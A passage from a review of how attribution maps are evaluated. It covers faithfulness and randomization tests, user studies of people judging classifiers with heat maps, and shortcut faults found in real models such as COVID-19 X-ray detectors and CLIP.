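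In *Two Black Boxes, One Solver*, Afifi (2026) studied networks that plan delivery routes by choosing one stop after another. He altered the stop that an attribution map ranked highest and checked whether the network changed its next choice. With gradient maps, the choice changed in about half the cases. Integrated gradients and a third method, DeepLIFT, gave results within 0.02 of the gradient's, averaged over all the networks.

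Yet the three methods gave high scores to different inputs. For the networks with an attention-based route encoder, the gradient assigned about 60% of its score to vehicle capacity and customer demand, while integrated gradients gave the largest share to delivery time windows. A dispatcher would get a different explanation from each method, and the deletion score does not help choose between them. This may be partly because the test alters a whole stop, including its demand and time window, so it cannot separate their effects.

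Afifi then repeated the test on copies of the networks with random weights:

| Encoder | Choice changed, trained | Choice changed, random weights | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.47 | 0.27 | 1.7 |
| Graph | 0.49 | 0.12 | 4.2 |
| Graph, with specialised sub-networks | 0.47 | 0.14 | 3.5 |

The trained networks have almost the same deletion scores, but those of the random controls differ. Afifi concludes that part of what the attention encoder's maps show comes from its architecture, not from learning.

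The control is valuable, but the ratio could also arise because a network with random weights gives the stops nearly equal probabilities, so that any small change alters its choice. The other measurements fit this explanation. Altering the top stop lowered the log-probability of the original choice by 6.18 in the trained attention networks, but by only 0.01 in the random ones. A faithful map should also identify the stops that affect a random network's choice, so a ratio near 1 would not by itself discredit the maps. Altering a randomly chosen stop in both networks would help to separate these explanations.

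In the third study, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) changed features inside a language model instead of words in its input. They used a sparse autoencoder to split one layer of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into 32,768 features. They trained a small classifier to recognise positive and negative film reviews from these features, and scored the features with SHAP, integrated gradients and a form of gradient times input. To see what the features actually do, they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how this changed the language model's preference for the word "wonderful" over "awful".

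With a non-linear classifier, the three methods' rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but with the size of the measured effects at only 0.20 to 0.28. None of the methods reliably predicted whether a feature would push the model towards "wonderful" or "awful". Agreement between attribution methods is therefore poor evidence that any of them is right, since methods built on similar calculations can share the same error.

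Part of the gap may also arise because the attribution scores explain the classifier, whereas the interventions measure the language model. The classifier may use features that don't affect the language model's next word. SHAP could then be right about the classifier and still fail this test.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP ranked a feature affected by the edit above an unaffected one about 79% of the time. When they deleted the only sentiment word, the figure was 52%, close to guessing. A missing word, like the missing boxes in Kim and colleagues' experiments, is hard to show on a map that scores only what is present.

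### Faithful to which changes?

These tests disagree partly because they make different changes to the input. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, build this into their definition of faithfulness. They work at Guide Labs, a company that trains language models to be interpretable, and one of them is Julius Adebayo, the first author of the 2018 randomization paper. They call an attribution method faithful with respect to a model, a set of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions:

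- **Agreement:** the scores predict the observed effect of each intervention to within ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for inputs altered in this way.

The earlier function g(x) = 4x − 3x² shows why the set of interventions matters. At x = 1, its gradient is −2, and integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 gives a score of 1. To predict how far the output falls when x decreases, multiply the score by the size of the decrease:

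| Change in x | Actual fall in output | Predicted by the gradient | Predicted by integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 0.9 | −0.17 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| From 1 to 0 | 1 | −2 | 1 |

With a tolerance of 0.05, the gradient is faithful only for the small change, and integrated gradients is faithful only for the complete removal. Sarpong and Commey describe a metric called infidelity, which averages the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output over a set of input changes. Which method scores better on this metric also depends on the input changes chosen.

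This definition fits debugging well because an engineer can choose interventions that test for the suspected fault. To find out whether a network relies on a hospital tag, the engineer would remove the tag. A map's predictions about tiny changes in brightness don't matter for this test.

Agreement can be trivial, though. If a method scores each word by removing it and recording the change in output, its scores perfectly predict the effect of removing single words, but they may be poor predictors of the effect of removing several. For the network with two watermarks, each watermark gets a score of 0, yet removing both changes the output from 1 to 0.

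The validity condition turns the older objection about strange inputs into a requirement. Madsen and colleagues meet it by training their model, Steerling-8B, to restore words hidden by a special symbol, so replacing a word with that symbol doesn't produce a strange input. As in ROAR, the model has learned to handle missing features, but here the engineer tests the same model that people use. The paper recommends training a model this way from the start. An engineer can also add the ability to an existing model through further training, but the guarantees are weaker and the training changes the model. To test an ordinary image classifier exactly as it is, the engineer has to look for changes that also occur in real data, such as the presence or absence of a tag on an X-ray.

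### Combining the tests

A third kind of test measures how stable a map is. Max-sensitivity, for example, is the largest change in the map when the input moves by no more than a small distance r. If the map changes a lot while the model's output hardly changes, an engineer should not rely on individual scores. Afifi tested a different kind of stability by training each network four times from different starting points. The four versions agreed on the most important stop only about half the time. This disagreement may reflect real differences between the networks, so it is weaker evidence against the maps than a large change within one network.

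Each test can catch errors that the others miss, as some of the simple procedures from earlier sections show:

| Procedure | Randomization | Perturbation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same score for every feature | Fails | Fails: it gives no order to test | Passes |
| Noise that depends only on the weights | Passes | Fails: no better than random on average | Passes |
| The gradient of 3x₁ + 0x₂ with its scores swapped | Passes | Fails: removing the top feature has no effect | Passes |
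| The gradient of x + 0.001 sin(5000x) | Passes | Fails for changes of practical size | Fails |

Perturbation is the only one of the three tests that compares the map with the model's behaviour, so it catches all four. Its result also depends most on the engineer's choices. A randomization test doesn't require choosing how to remove a feature, and it can show that a good perturbation score does not depend on what the model has learned. For example, an edge detector's map might score better than a random deletion order, since edges often matter to image classifiers, but it would fail the randomization test.

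In their ten-item checklist for papers that use attribution, Sarpong and Commey ask authors to report at least one randomization check, one faithfulness metric and one stability metric. The other items cover the model and the exact output explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline, how the method represents a missing feature, the sampling or integration path, the method's axioms, the approximation error, and known failures in that setting. Authors must also state whether the map shows signed or absolute scores, a choice that decided several of the disputes about randomization.

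Sarpong and Commey recommend doing the calculations with Quantus, a software toolkit, so that other researchers can reproduce the numbers. Their survey sorts evaluation methods by whether they aim to measure faithfulness to the model, stability, agreement with human annotations, or the soundness of the metrics themselves. Unlike the three required checks, tests with a planted fault have a known answer.

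The proposed checklist sets no pass marks. One of its sample reports gives an insertion score of 0.74 for an image classifier, which means little without the score for a random order. Asking for only one faithfulness metric also lets authors choose the one on which their method scores best. Elsewhere in the survey, Sarpong and Commey give the better advice to use several different metrics and report where the results disagree. For debugging, at least one of those metrics should test the input change that the engineer cares about.

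## Studies of people judging models with attribution maps

Even a map that ranks a spurious signal highest helps only if someone recognises the fault and acts on it. None of the computed scores measures whether people do this, so researchers have also given people maps and asked them to judge the model. If people judge it badly, the maps are of little use for debugging, however faithful they are. Good judgements don't prove that the maps are faithful, though, as Jacovi and Goldberg's example of the highlighted punctuation marks showed.

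### Quality testers for a dog-breed classifier

In their 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues asked 54 people recruited through a university mailing list to act as quality testers for an imaginary company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80% reported some experience with machine learning. The testers saw photographs of four dog breeds at a time, each with the model's predicted breed and an attribution map. They rated whether the model was ready to sell, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason.

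There were five conditions. One model was sound. Another had learned to recognise each breed by its background, such as snow for the Great Pyrenees. A third had trained on entirely random labels, a much cruder fault than the 10% of wrong labels in the team's computed tests. A fourth had a random output layer, and in the last condition a sound model received breeds it had never seen. These are the median ratings for three of the models, with the reported means in brackets:

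| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4 (3.88) | 4 (3.77) | 3 (2.81) |
| Relies on backgrounds | 2 (2.35) | 2 (1.98) | 3 (3.05) |
| Trained on random labels | 1 | 2 (1.31) | 1 (1.94) |

The last row contains a mistake, because ratings with a median of 2 on this scale must have a mean of at least 1.5. The paper may have swapped the medians for SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Either way, the testers clearly rejected the model.

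Participants also rejected the model with the random output layer and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds. In all three cases, their main reason was that the predicted breeds were wrong, and they rarely mentioned the maps. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rely mainly on a model's predictions to decide whether it is defective.

For the model that relied on backgrounds, most testers using each of the three methods said that the map had not highlighted the part of the image they expected. Yet their ratings varied widely, and some still recommended the model. People seem to find a strange map less convincing than a wrong answer as evidence that a model is faulty.

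The maps did influence the ratings, though. The sound model made the same predictions whichever method explained it, but its mean rating was about one point lower with integrated gradients than with the gradient. With integrated gradients, the faulty model's mean rating was slightly higher than the sound model's. An engineer who used these maps in the same way might hold back a sound model and release a faulty one.

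The study had no group that saw predictions without maps, so it can't show whether the gradient and SmoothGrad maps caused the low ratings of the background model. The photographs may also have revealed the fault, since the team had pasted the dogs onto the backgrounds.

### Warned and unwarned testers

The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added the missing comparison. The team asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers on the same scale, and warned a randomly chosen group that a model might rely on spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, scores from the concept-based method TCAV, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or predictions alone. The medians were:

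| Explanation | Sound model, not warned | Sound model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

With SmoothGrad, the median rating for the faulty model was 3, compared with 4 when people saw no explanation. The sound model's median stayed at 4, which suggests that the maps raised doubts about the faulty model in particular. When people saw influential training images, the median was 3 for both models, which looks more like general caution.

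A shift in the median rating from 4 to 3 does not show that people found the fault. Someone who gives a 3, the middle of the scale, neither approves nor rejects the model, and may or may not know what is wrong with it. The shift may also reflect only a small change in the ratings. If five people give ratings of 3, 3, 4, 4 and 4, the median falls by a full point when one of them changes from 4 to 3. The difference in mean ratings between SmoothGrad and no explanation was statistically significant for people without a warning, but not for those with one.

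Surprisingly, the warning did not lower the SmoothGrad median, though people who know what to look for should find it more easily. The median fell to 2 only among warned TCAV users, who could probably look up the score for the suspected signal directly instead of interpreting a heat map. But they also rated the sound model lower, and the gap between the two models was one point, as with SmoothGrad. Part of their rejection may therefore reflect higher standards rather than better detection.

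A warning alone was no help at all. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty model higher than the sound one.

### Spotting wrong answers and predicting the model

Debugging often starts when someone notices a wrong answer. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested whether attribution maps help people notice these errors. They asked 320 people without special training to judge whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence in it. Some also saw a Grad-CAM map, a map from Extremal Perturbation (which searches for the small areas that best preserve the class score), or the three most similar training images from the predicted class. Another group saw heat maps from a program that outlines the most eye-catching object in a photograph without using the classifier.

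| Shown in addition to label and confidence | Correct judgements, ImageNet | Correct judgements, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Heat map that ignores the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training images | 76.1% | 57.2% |

The differences between people who used Grad-CAM and people who used a heat map that ignores the classifier were not statistically significant, even though Grad-CAM passed the 2018 randomization test and the other heat map would fail any such test. Nguyen and colleagues also estimated the results for ordinary photographs in their natural proportions. On ImageNet, people with any of the three kinds of heat map did 6 to 8 percentage points better than software that accepted every label above a confidence threshold, while people who saw only the confidence did 4 points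 better. Some of the benefit therefore seems to come from pointing out the object, which requires no information about the model.

On dog breeds, Extremal Perturbation and the similar images made people significantly worse, probably because a map highlighting a dog's head looks equally sensible whether the breed is right or wrong. The task was also very hard. Two thirds of the images in the pool had wrong labels, so always answering "wrong" would have scored about 67%, higher than any group scored on the dogs.

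Maps that matched hand-drawn boxes around the objects did not reliably help users more. The researchers had also planned to test the gradient, integrated gradients and SHAP, but dropped them after a pilot study because their maps were too noisy to be useful. In a separate test with 11 AI experts, similar images were more useful than Grad-CAM maps.

Another way to measure understanding is to ask people to predict what the model will do. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect the cat or horse in each of 14 photographs. Before each prediction, participants studied 12 similar examples of the network's successes and failures. Half of the participants also saw LRP maps of these examples.

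People predicted 60.7% of the outcomes correctly with maps and 55.1% without them. The difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.045) and amounts to less than one extra correct prediction per 14 photographs. Across all participants, accuracy was 79% when the network had correctly detected the animal, 47% when it had reported one that wasn't there, and 37% when it had missed one. People expected the network to be right on 67% of these photographs, but it was right on only 43%. They did worst on the network's errors, which matter most for debugging. Alqaraawi and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to compare these kinds of outcome.

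The maps changed what people paid attention to. Participants were asked what the network responded to. With maps, 84% of the features they mentioned were things a map can highlight, such as legs or ears, compared with 55% without maps. They mentioned general properties such as colour less often. This could make it harder to find a fault in how a model handles blur or lighting.

The attribution method may partly explain the poor predictions. The study used LRP's α2β1 rule on VGG-16, where Sixt and colleagues had found that the rule gives nearly the same map whichever class it explains. A more faithful method might have helped people more.

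### Whether people notice a bad map

Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, varied the quality of the map while keeping the model's predictions the same. In their randomized trial, 1,058 people guessed the ages of people in photographs, mostly with the help of a model's prediction. Some also saw a map, which came from integrated gradients on the same model, from a second model that had learned to use background brightness, or from a program that placed random blobs near the edge of the picture.

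| Participants saw | Average error in years | Rating of the map (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Photograph and prediction | 8.4 | |
| The same, with the model's own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| The same, with the background model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| The same, with a random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |

The model's predictions helped, but adding a map of any kind made no significant difference. Bad maps did not significantly reduce trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. The map ratings are hard to interpret because a single survey question covered both whether the explanations were easy to understand and whether they seemed reasonable. Even so, the score of 4.71 for random blobs is worrying.

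Some participants noticed that the maps were wrong. One remarked that the model was bad at recognising faces, but "the ages sound mostly correct so i sort of went with it". That was reasonable here because the predictions came from a good model, but relying on plausible predictions is a poor way to find spurious signals, which typically produce good predictions for bad reasons. Giving the model a name and a picture reduced the average error to 8.0 years, the same as showing its own map.

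Familiar images make such results hard to interpret, since people can judge a face or a dog without any explanation. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, avoided this by using abstract curves. Each curve contained a peak or a valley that determined its class, hidden among random ups and downs of similar size. A simulated AI always classified the curves correctly. The heat map either marked the stretch containing the peak or valley or was shifted to cover only part of it. The 200 participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

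| Overlap between heat map and correct region | Correct predictions | People who could describe the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Correct maps did help here. Participants' predictions were significantly less accurate at 70% overlap than at 100%, while the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. A mostly correct map can therefore be almost useless to a person, at least when its error is a shift to one side. Individual results varied widely. With fully correct maps, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80% of the predictions right, but many others did little better than chance. At 70% and 55% overlap, nobody got more than 75% right.

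Even a perfect map only showed people where to look, and they still had to work out what mattered there. Of the 23 successful participants, only 12 could describe the rule. People were also poor judges of their own understanding. At 70% overlap, 40% agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although their predictions were close to guessing. So an engineer's feeling that a map makes sense is weak evidence that the map has revealed anything.

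The AI in this experiment had no fault for participants to find. Baer and colleagues suggest varying the quality of the model and the quality of the explanation separately, to test whether people recognise flawed reasoning when a correct map shows it.

### Who took part and what they could see

Few participants were the engineers that debugging tools are meant for. Of the 200 people in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, 51 were machine learning researchers or practitioners and 52 had no familiarity with the subject. The study's medians combine all 200 participants. Experts might read the maps better, but nobody has tested enough of them to know.

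Adebayo and colleagues also acknowledge that their testers may have relied on the predicted labels because they could recognise the dogs. With X-rays, people without medical training couldn't tell that a diagnosis was wrong, so they might pay more attention to the maps, but they wouldn't know which part of the X-ray the model should be using.

In three of the four faulty conditions of the 2020 study, participants could easily see wrong labels. Judging those models by their labels was sensible, so these conditions show that people prefer simpler evidence when it is available. They don't show how well people can use maps when they need them, and the models that relied on spurious signals are the better test of that.

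People may do better when the fault is obvious. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment by the inventors of LIME with a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Participants trusted the classifier less after seeing the maps, but the same people rated it before and after, so some of the change may have come from thinking about it a second time.

The participants also saw a fixed set of images. Unlike an engineer, they couldn't choose others, or erase a suspicious background and check whether the prediction changed. The studies measure how well people judge a model from the maps they are given. Someone who uses a map only to decide what to test next might do better.

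## Faults found in real models

The best evidence in favour of attribution maps comes from several research teams that used them to choose what to test next and found faults that nobody had planted. In each case, a map suggested what a model might be relying on, and the researchers needed a separate test to find out whether it was.

### A horse classifier that read the caption

Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to subtle cues. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) looked for similar behaviour in two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes a photograph by statistics about its small patches. Both were very accurate on horses.

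The neural network's LRP map highlighted the horse and its rider. On some photographs, the Fisher vector classifier's map instead highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag.

The maps suggested that the Fisher vector classifier was using the tag, and two image alterations confirmed it. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs weakened this classifier's decision but hardly affected the neural network's. Pasting a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's answer from "car" to "horse". The second result is stronger evidence, because damage to a picture might weaken any decision but would not usually make a classifier label a car as a horse.

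The main article reports no randomization test of these maps. The 2018 tests don't show whether the maps would pass one, since they covered neural networks and not Fisher vectors, and LRP's results depend on which of its rules a researcher uses. But the Ferrari result doesn't depend on LRP, and would be just as convincing if the idea of testing the tag had come from a guess or from a method that fails every sanity check.

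Lapuschkin and colleagues also automated part of the search for faults. Their program computes the maps for many images, shrinks them to a common size and groups those with similar patterns, so a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. For the horse photographs, the program found four groups: horses with riders, tags on upright photographs, tags on wide photographs, and hurdles or other riding equipment.

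The team already knew about the tag, but the program also found a fault they had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The neural network accepts only square images, so software pads the others at the edges. On aeroplane photographs, the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to use it. The network's output changed strongly when the researchers changed the padding method.

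The program works best on faults that appear in the same place in many images. It split the photographs with the tag into two groups by shape, so a fault whose position varied more might not form a group.

### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the pandemic, many teams reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained similar networks on similar data. The X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital and those with COVID-19 from an online collection of images from scientific publications and websites, so any consistent difference between the two sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

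Before making any attribution maps, the team tested the networks on outside data, X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, Spain. The networks lost half of their predictive performance, and simpler networks did no better. The loss remained when the team counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. These results suggested that the networks had learned something specific to the original data sources, but did not show what it was.

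DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, which averages integrated gradients over many baselines, in this case X-rays without COVID-19. The attribution maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the edges of the image, the shoulders, and the letters that label the left or right side of the body.

The team then tested two of these leads by editing X-rays:

| Edit | Effect on the predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
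|---|---|---|
| Give a positive X-ray the side marker from a negative one | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
| Give a negative X-ray the side marker from a positive one | Multiplied by about 1,000,000 | 4 of 1,000 |
| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

The random patches were the same size as the edited areas, so they show that the effect did not come from editing alone. But each row describes only one example, so the edits show that the network responds to markers and shoulders, not how much of its overall accuracy depends on them.

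Integrated gradients had mixed results in the 2018 randomization tests. Expected gradients probably has the same weakness, because both methods multiply by the difference between the image and a baseline. An earlier example showed that integrated gradients can give a score of zero to a hospital tag that affects the output, so DeGrave and colleagues go too far when they defend their choice by saying that such methods provably give importance to important pixels. The maps were still useful here, because the team tested the hypotheses it drew from them.

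DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, even in images from new hospitals, so a shortcut based on either could go undetected if the model were tested only on outside data.

### Models that learn without labels

Many classifiers now build on a larger model trained on unlabelled images, and any fault in that model may pass to every classifier built on it. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for such faults with BiLRP, a version of LRP that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. A journal published their article as *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025).

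For two photographs of garbage trucks, the BiLRP map of a model called CLIP connected the logos in the corners. The maps of two other models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, connected the trucks themselves. If the maps were right, adding a logo to every picture should confuse a classifier built on CLIP but not the other two:

| Model | Marked by the map | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy with a logo on every picture |
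|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Logo | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Truck | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| Barlow Twins | Truck | 80.2% | 80.2% |

This is unusually good evidence, because the maps correctly predicted which model would lose accuracy. Removing the parts of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy on the pictures with logos back up to 85.0%.

The other image tests were less direct. On pictures of fish, the maps of all three models marked people rather than the fish. Using only pictures with people in them, and balancing the classes, lowered accuracy by 7.5 percentage points for Barlow Twins and 3.6 for SimCLR. But accuracy also fell by 2 points for an ordinary classifier trained with labels, so these pictures may simply be harder.

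The maps suggested that a medical version of CLIP matched chest X-rays of COVID-19 cases by the writing on them. A classifier built on it wrongly reported COVID-19 in 10 of the 25 healthy X-rays (40%) from the collection where most of this writing would matter, and in none of the healthy X-rays from the other source. That fits the explanation, but the sample is small and the sources differ in other ways. Erasing the writing would have been a better test.

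Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a program that finds defective products by comparing photographs with pictures of good ones. Its ordinary LRP maps mostly marked the defect but also scattered some scores over the background. Splitting the scores between coarse and fine detail showed that the background scores came mainly from fine detail, which a standard heat map would not have revealed. When the team switched to resizing software that smooths out fine detail, the share of defects the program missed rose from 4% to 26%. In their preprint, they claim to be the first to show such faults in unsupervised learning, but *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported them in every defect-finding model it studied.

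The preprint's main text includes no randomization test of BiLRP. Since BiLRP multiplies LRP maps, it could share the insensitivity of LRP's positive rule. The truck maps at least show that BiLRP responds to differences between whole models.

### Brain outlines and silent recordings

Some follow-up tests are less convincing. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues, 2025) studied networks that detect Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. Software often removes the skull from a scan first, which leaves the brain with a sharp outline. LRP maps suggested that the networks relied on this outline.

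To test this, the team trained new networks on scans reduced to pure black and white, which removes the brain's texture but keeps its shape. Accuracy was 78% to 82%, depending on the brightness threshold, compared with 82% for the full scans without skulls. A network can therefore do about as well without texture. That doesn't prove the original network ignored texture, because the test, like ROAR, used new networks.

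It also doesn't prove that the network used an artefact. Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, so the brain's shape contains real medical evidence, and the team had chosen their thresholds to preserve signs of shrinkage. To tell whether the network used the artefact or the real evidence, one could alter only the edge left by the software and check whether the original network's answer changes.

The map itself adds little evidence. The team used LRP's α1β0 rule, which Sixt and colleagues had proved insensitive to a network's upper layers. Such a method might mark the strong edge between a brain and a black background regardless of what the network had learned.

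*All I Hear is Noise* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) found a likely fault without using attribution first. Jouaiti and Ma trained classifiers to detect illnesses from voice recordings, then trained others on only the silent parts. On TORGO, a collection of recordings of speakers with and without a speech disorder, one type of classifier scored 0.90 on silence and 0.87 on full recordings, where 1 is perfect. The silence apparently contained clues about how the recordings had been made. On the two collections for Parkinson's disease, the same type of classifier did worse on silence.

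The Shapley values that Jouaiti and Ma then computed for TORGO pointed to loudness, which depends on the microphone and its distance from the speaker. After they equalised the loudness of the recordings, the score was 0.83, about the same as the 0.82 for full recordings with the same features, and the Shapley values pointed to other features. Either the classifier had never relied on loudness, or it used something else in its place. The scores are also very uncertain, because TORGO has only 15 speakers, with about three of them in the test set.

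### Comparing maps with radiologists' markings

Arun, Gaw and colleagues tested eight attribution methods on networks that detect a collapsed lung or pneumonia in chest X-rays (*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, 2020). They checked whether the maps marked the diseased area, changed when the networks' weights were randomized, and stayed similar between separately trained networks.

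Unlike the 2018 study, theirs set a pass mark for randomization. A method passed if its maps before and after randomization were less alike, by SSIM, than its maps of two different patients. The last column of this table compares how well the maps marked pneumonia with trained and with random weights:

| Method | Randomization: collapsed lung | Randomization: pneumonia | Marks pneumonia better with trained weights? |
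|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Fail | Pass | Yes |
| SmoothGrad | Fail | Pass | No, worse |
| Integrated gradients | Fail | Fail | No difference |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Fail | Pass | No, worse |
| Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| XRAI (integrated gradients added up over regions) | Fail | Fail | Yes |
| Guided backpropagation | Pass | Pass | No difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Pass | Pass | Yes |

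Guided backpropagation passes twice and the gradient fails once, the opposite of what the 2018 results suggest. The pass mark may partly explain this. Chest X-rays look much alike, so a method that partly redraws the image gives similar maps for different patients, which makes its pass mark easy to reach. Gradient maps are noisy and may differ about as much between patients as after randomization, so a small difference can decide the result.

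XRAI marked the diseased areas best, but it failed both randomization tests. It also gave the most similar maps for separately trained networks. That similarity isn't clearly a strength, since an edge detector, which ignores the network, would get a perfect score.

Arun and colleagues also tested a single average map of where the disease had appeared in earlier patients. This map uses neither the network nor the X-ray being examined, yet for pneumonia it matched the marked areas better than seven of the eight methods did. Networks trained specifically to locate the disease did better than any attribution method, and the researchers recommend using them to find the diseased area.

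Saporta, Lungren, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2022) measured how accurately seven attribution methods identified signs of ten conditions on X-rays by comparing their heat maps with radiologists' markings. Harvard Medical School's *Approach to Demystify Black Box AI Not Ready for Prime Time* presents the result as a warning not to rely on heat maps in medicine yet, but also says they could help doctors see when a model is focusing on irrelevant spots. However, a map that correctly showed a model focusing on irrelevant spots would disagree with the radiologists' markings and get a low score.

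Agreement with a radiologist measures whether a map is plausible. Whether it is also faithful depends on what the network uses:

| Network relies on | Map marks | Agrees with the radiologist? | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lungs | Lungs | Yes | Yes |
| Lungs | Hospital tag | No | No |
| Hospital tag | Lungs | Yes | No |
| Hospital tag | Hospital tag | No | Yes |

The comparison gives the right result only when the network is sound, but an engineer needs the map when the network is faulty. Arun and colleagues give a realistic example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network may learn to look for the tube. Much of the tube can lie outside the area that radiologists mark.

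A map that highlights the right area doesn't rule out a fault in the model. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which LRP maps highlighted the areas that radiologists considered important, but Bassi and Attux also found signs of bias in the data. *Saliency-Bench*, a collection of tests for attribution methods, describes good maps as both showing what influences the model and matching human reasoning, but a faithful map of a faulty model cannot do both.

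### Failures that nobody reports

Teams are more likely to write a paper when attribution maps reveal a fault, such as a horse classifier's reliance on captions. They are less likely to write one when the maps reveal nothing, even if the model has a fault, or when a map points to a suspicious corner that turns out to have no effect. Reviews such as *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* list shortcuts from many fields, but they can only include those that somebody found and reported.

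The published cases show that attribution maps can help engineers find real faults, but not how often they do. Ten successes could be out of twelve faults or a thousand. The number of false leads matters too, because testing each one takes time. The horse and truck cases also come from groups that include developers of LRP, who had good reason to look for successes and the expertise to choose suitable settings.

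A few faults that attribution maps missed, such as the aeroplane padding, are known because another method found them. In COVIDx, a public collection of COVID-19 X-rays, *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found that image sharpness and contrast differed between patients with and without the disease. It used networks trained to detect such differences, and no attribution maps. These differences, like the planted blur, would be hard to find with a map.

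Tests with planted faults don't measure how often attribution maps reveal natural ones. To estimate that, researchers would have to choose a set of models in advance, record and test every fault the maps suggest, and search the same models for faults by other means.
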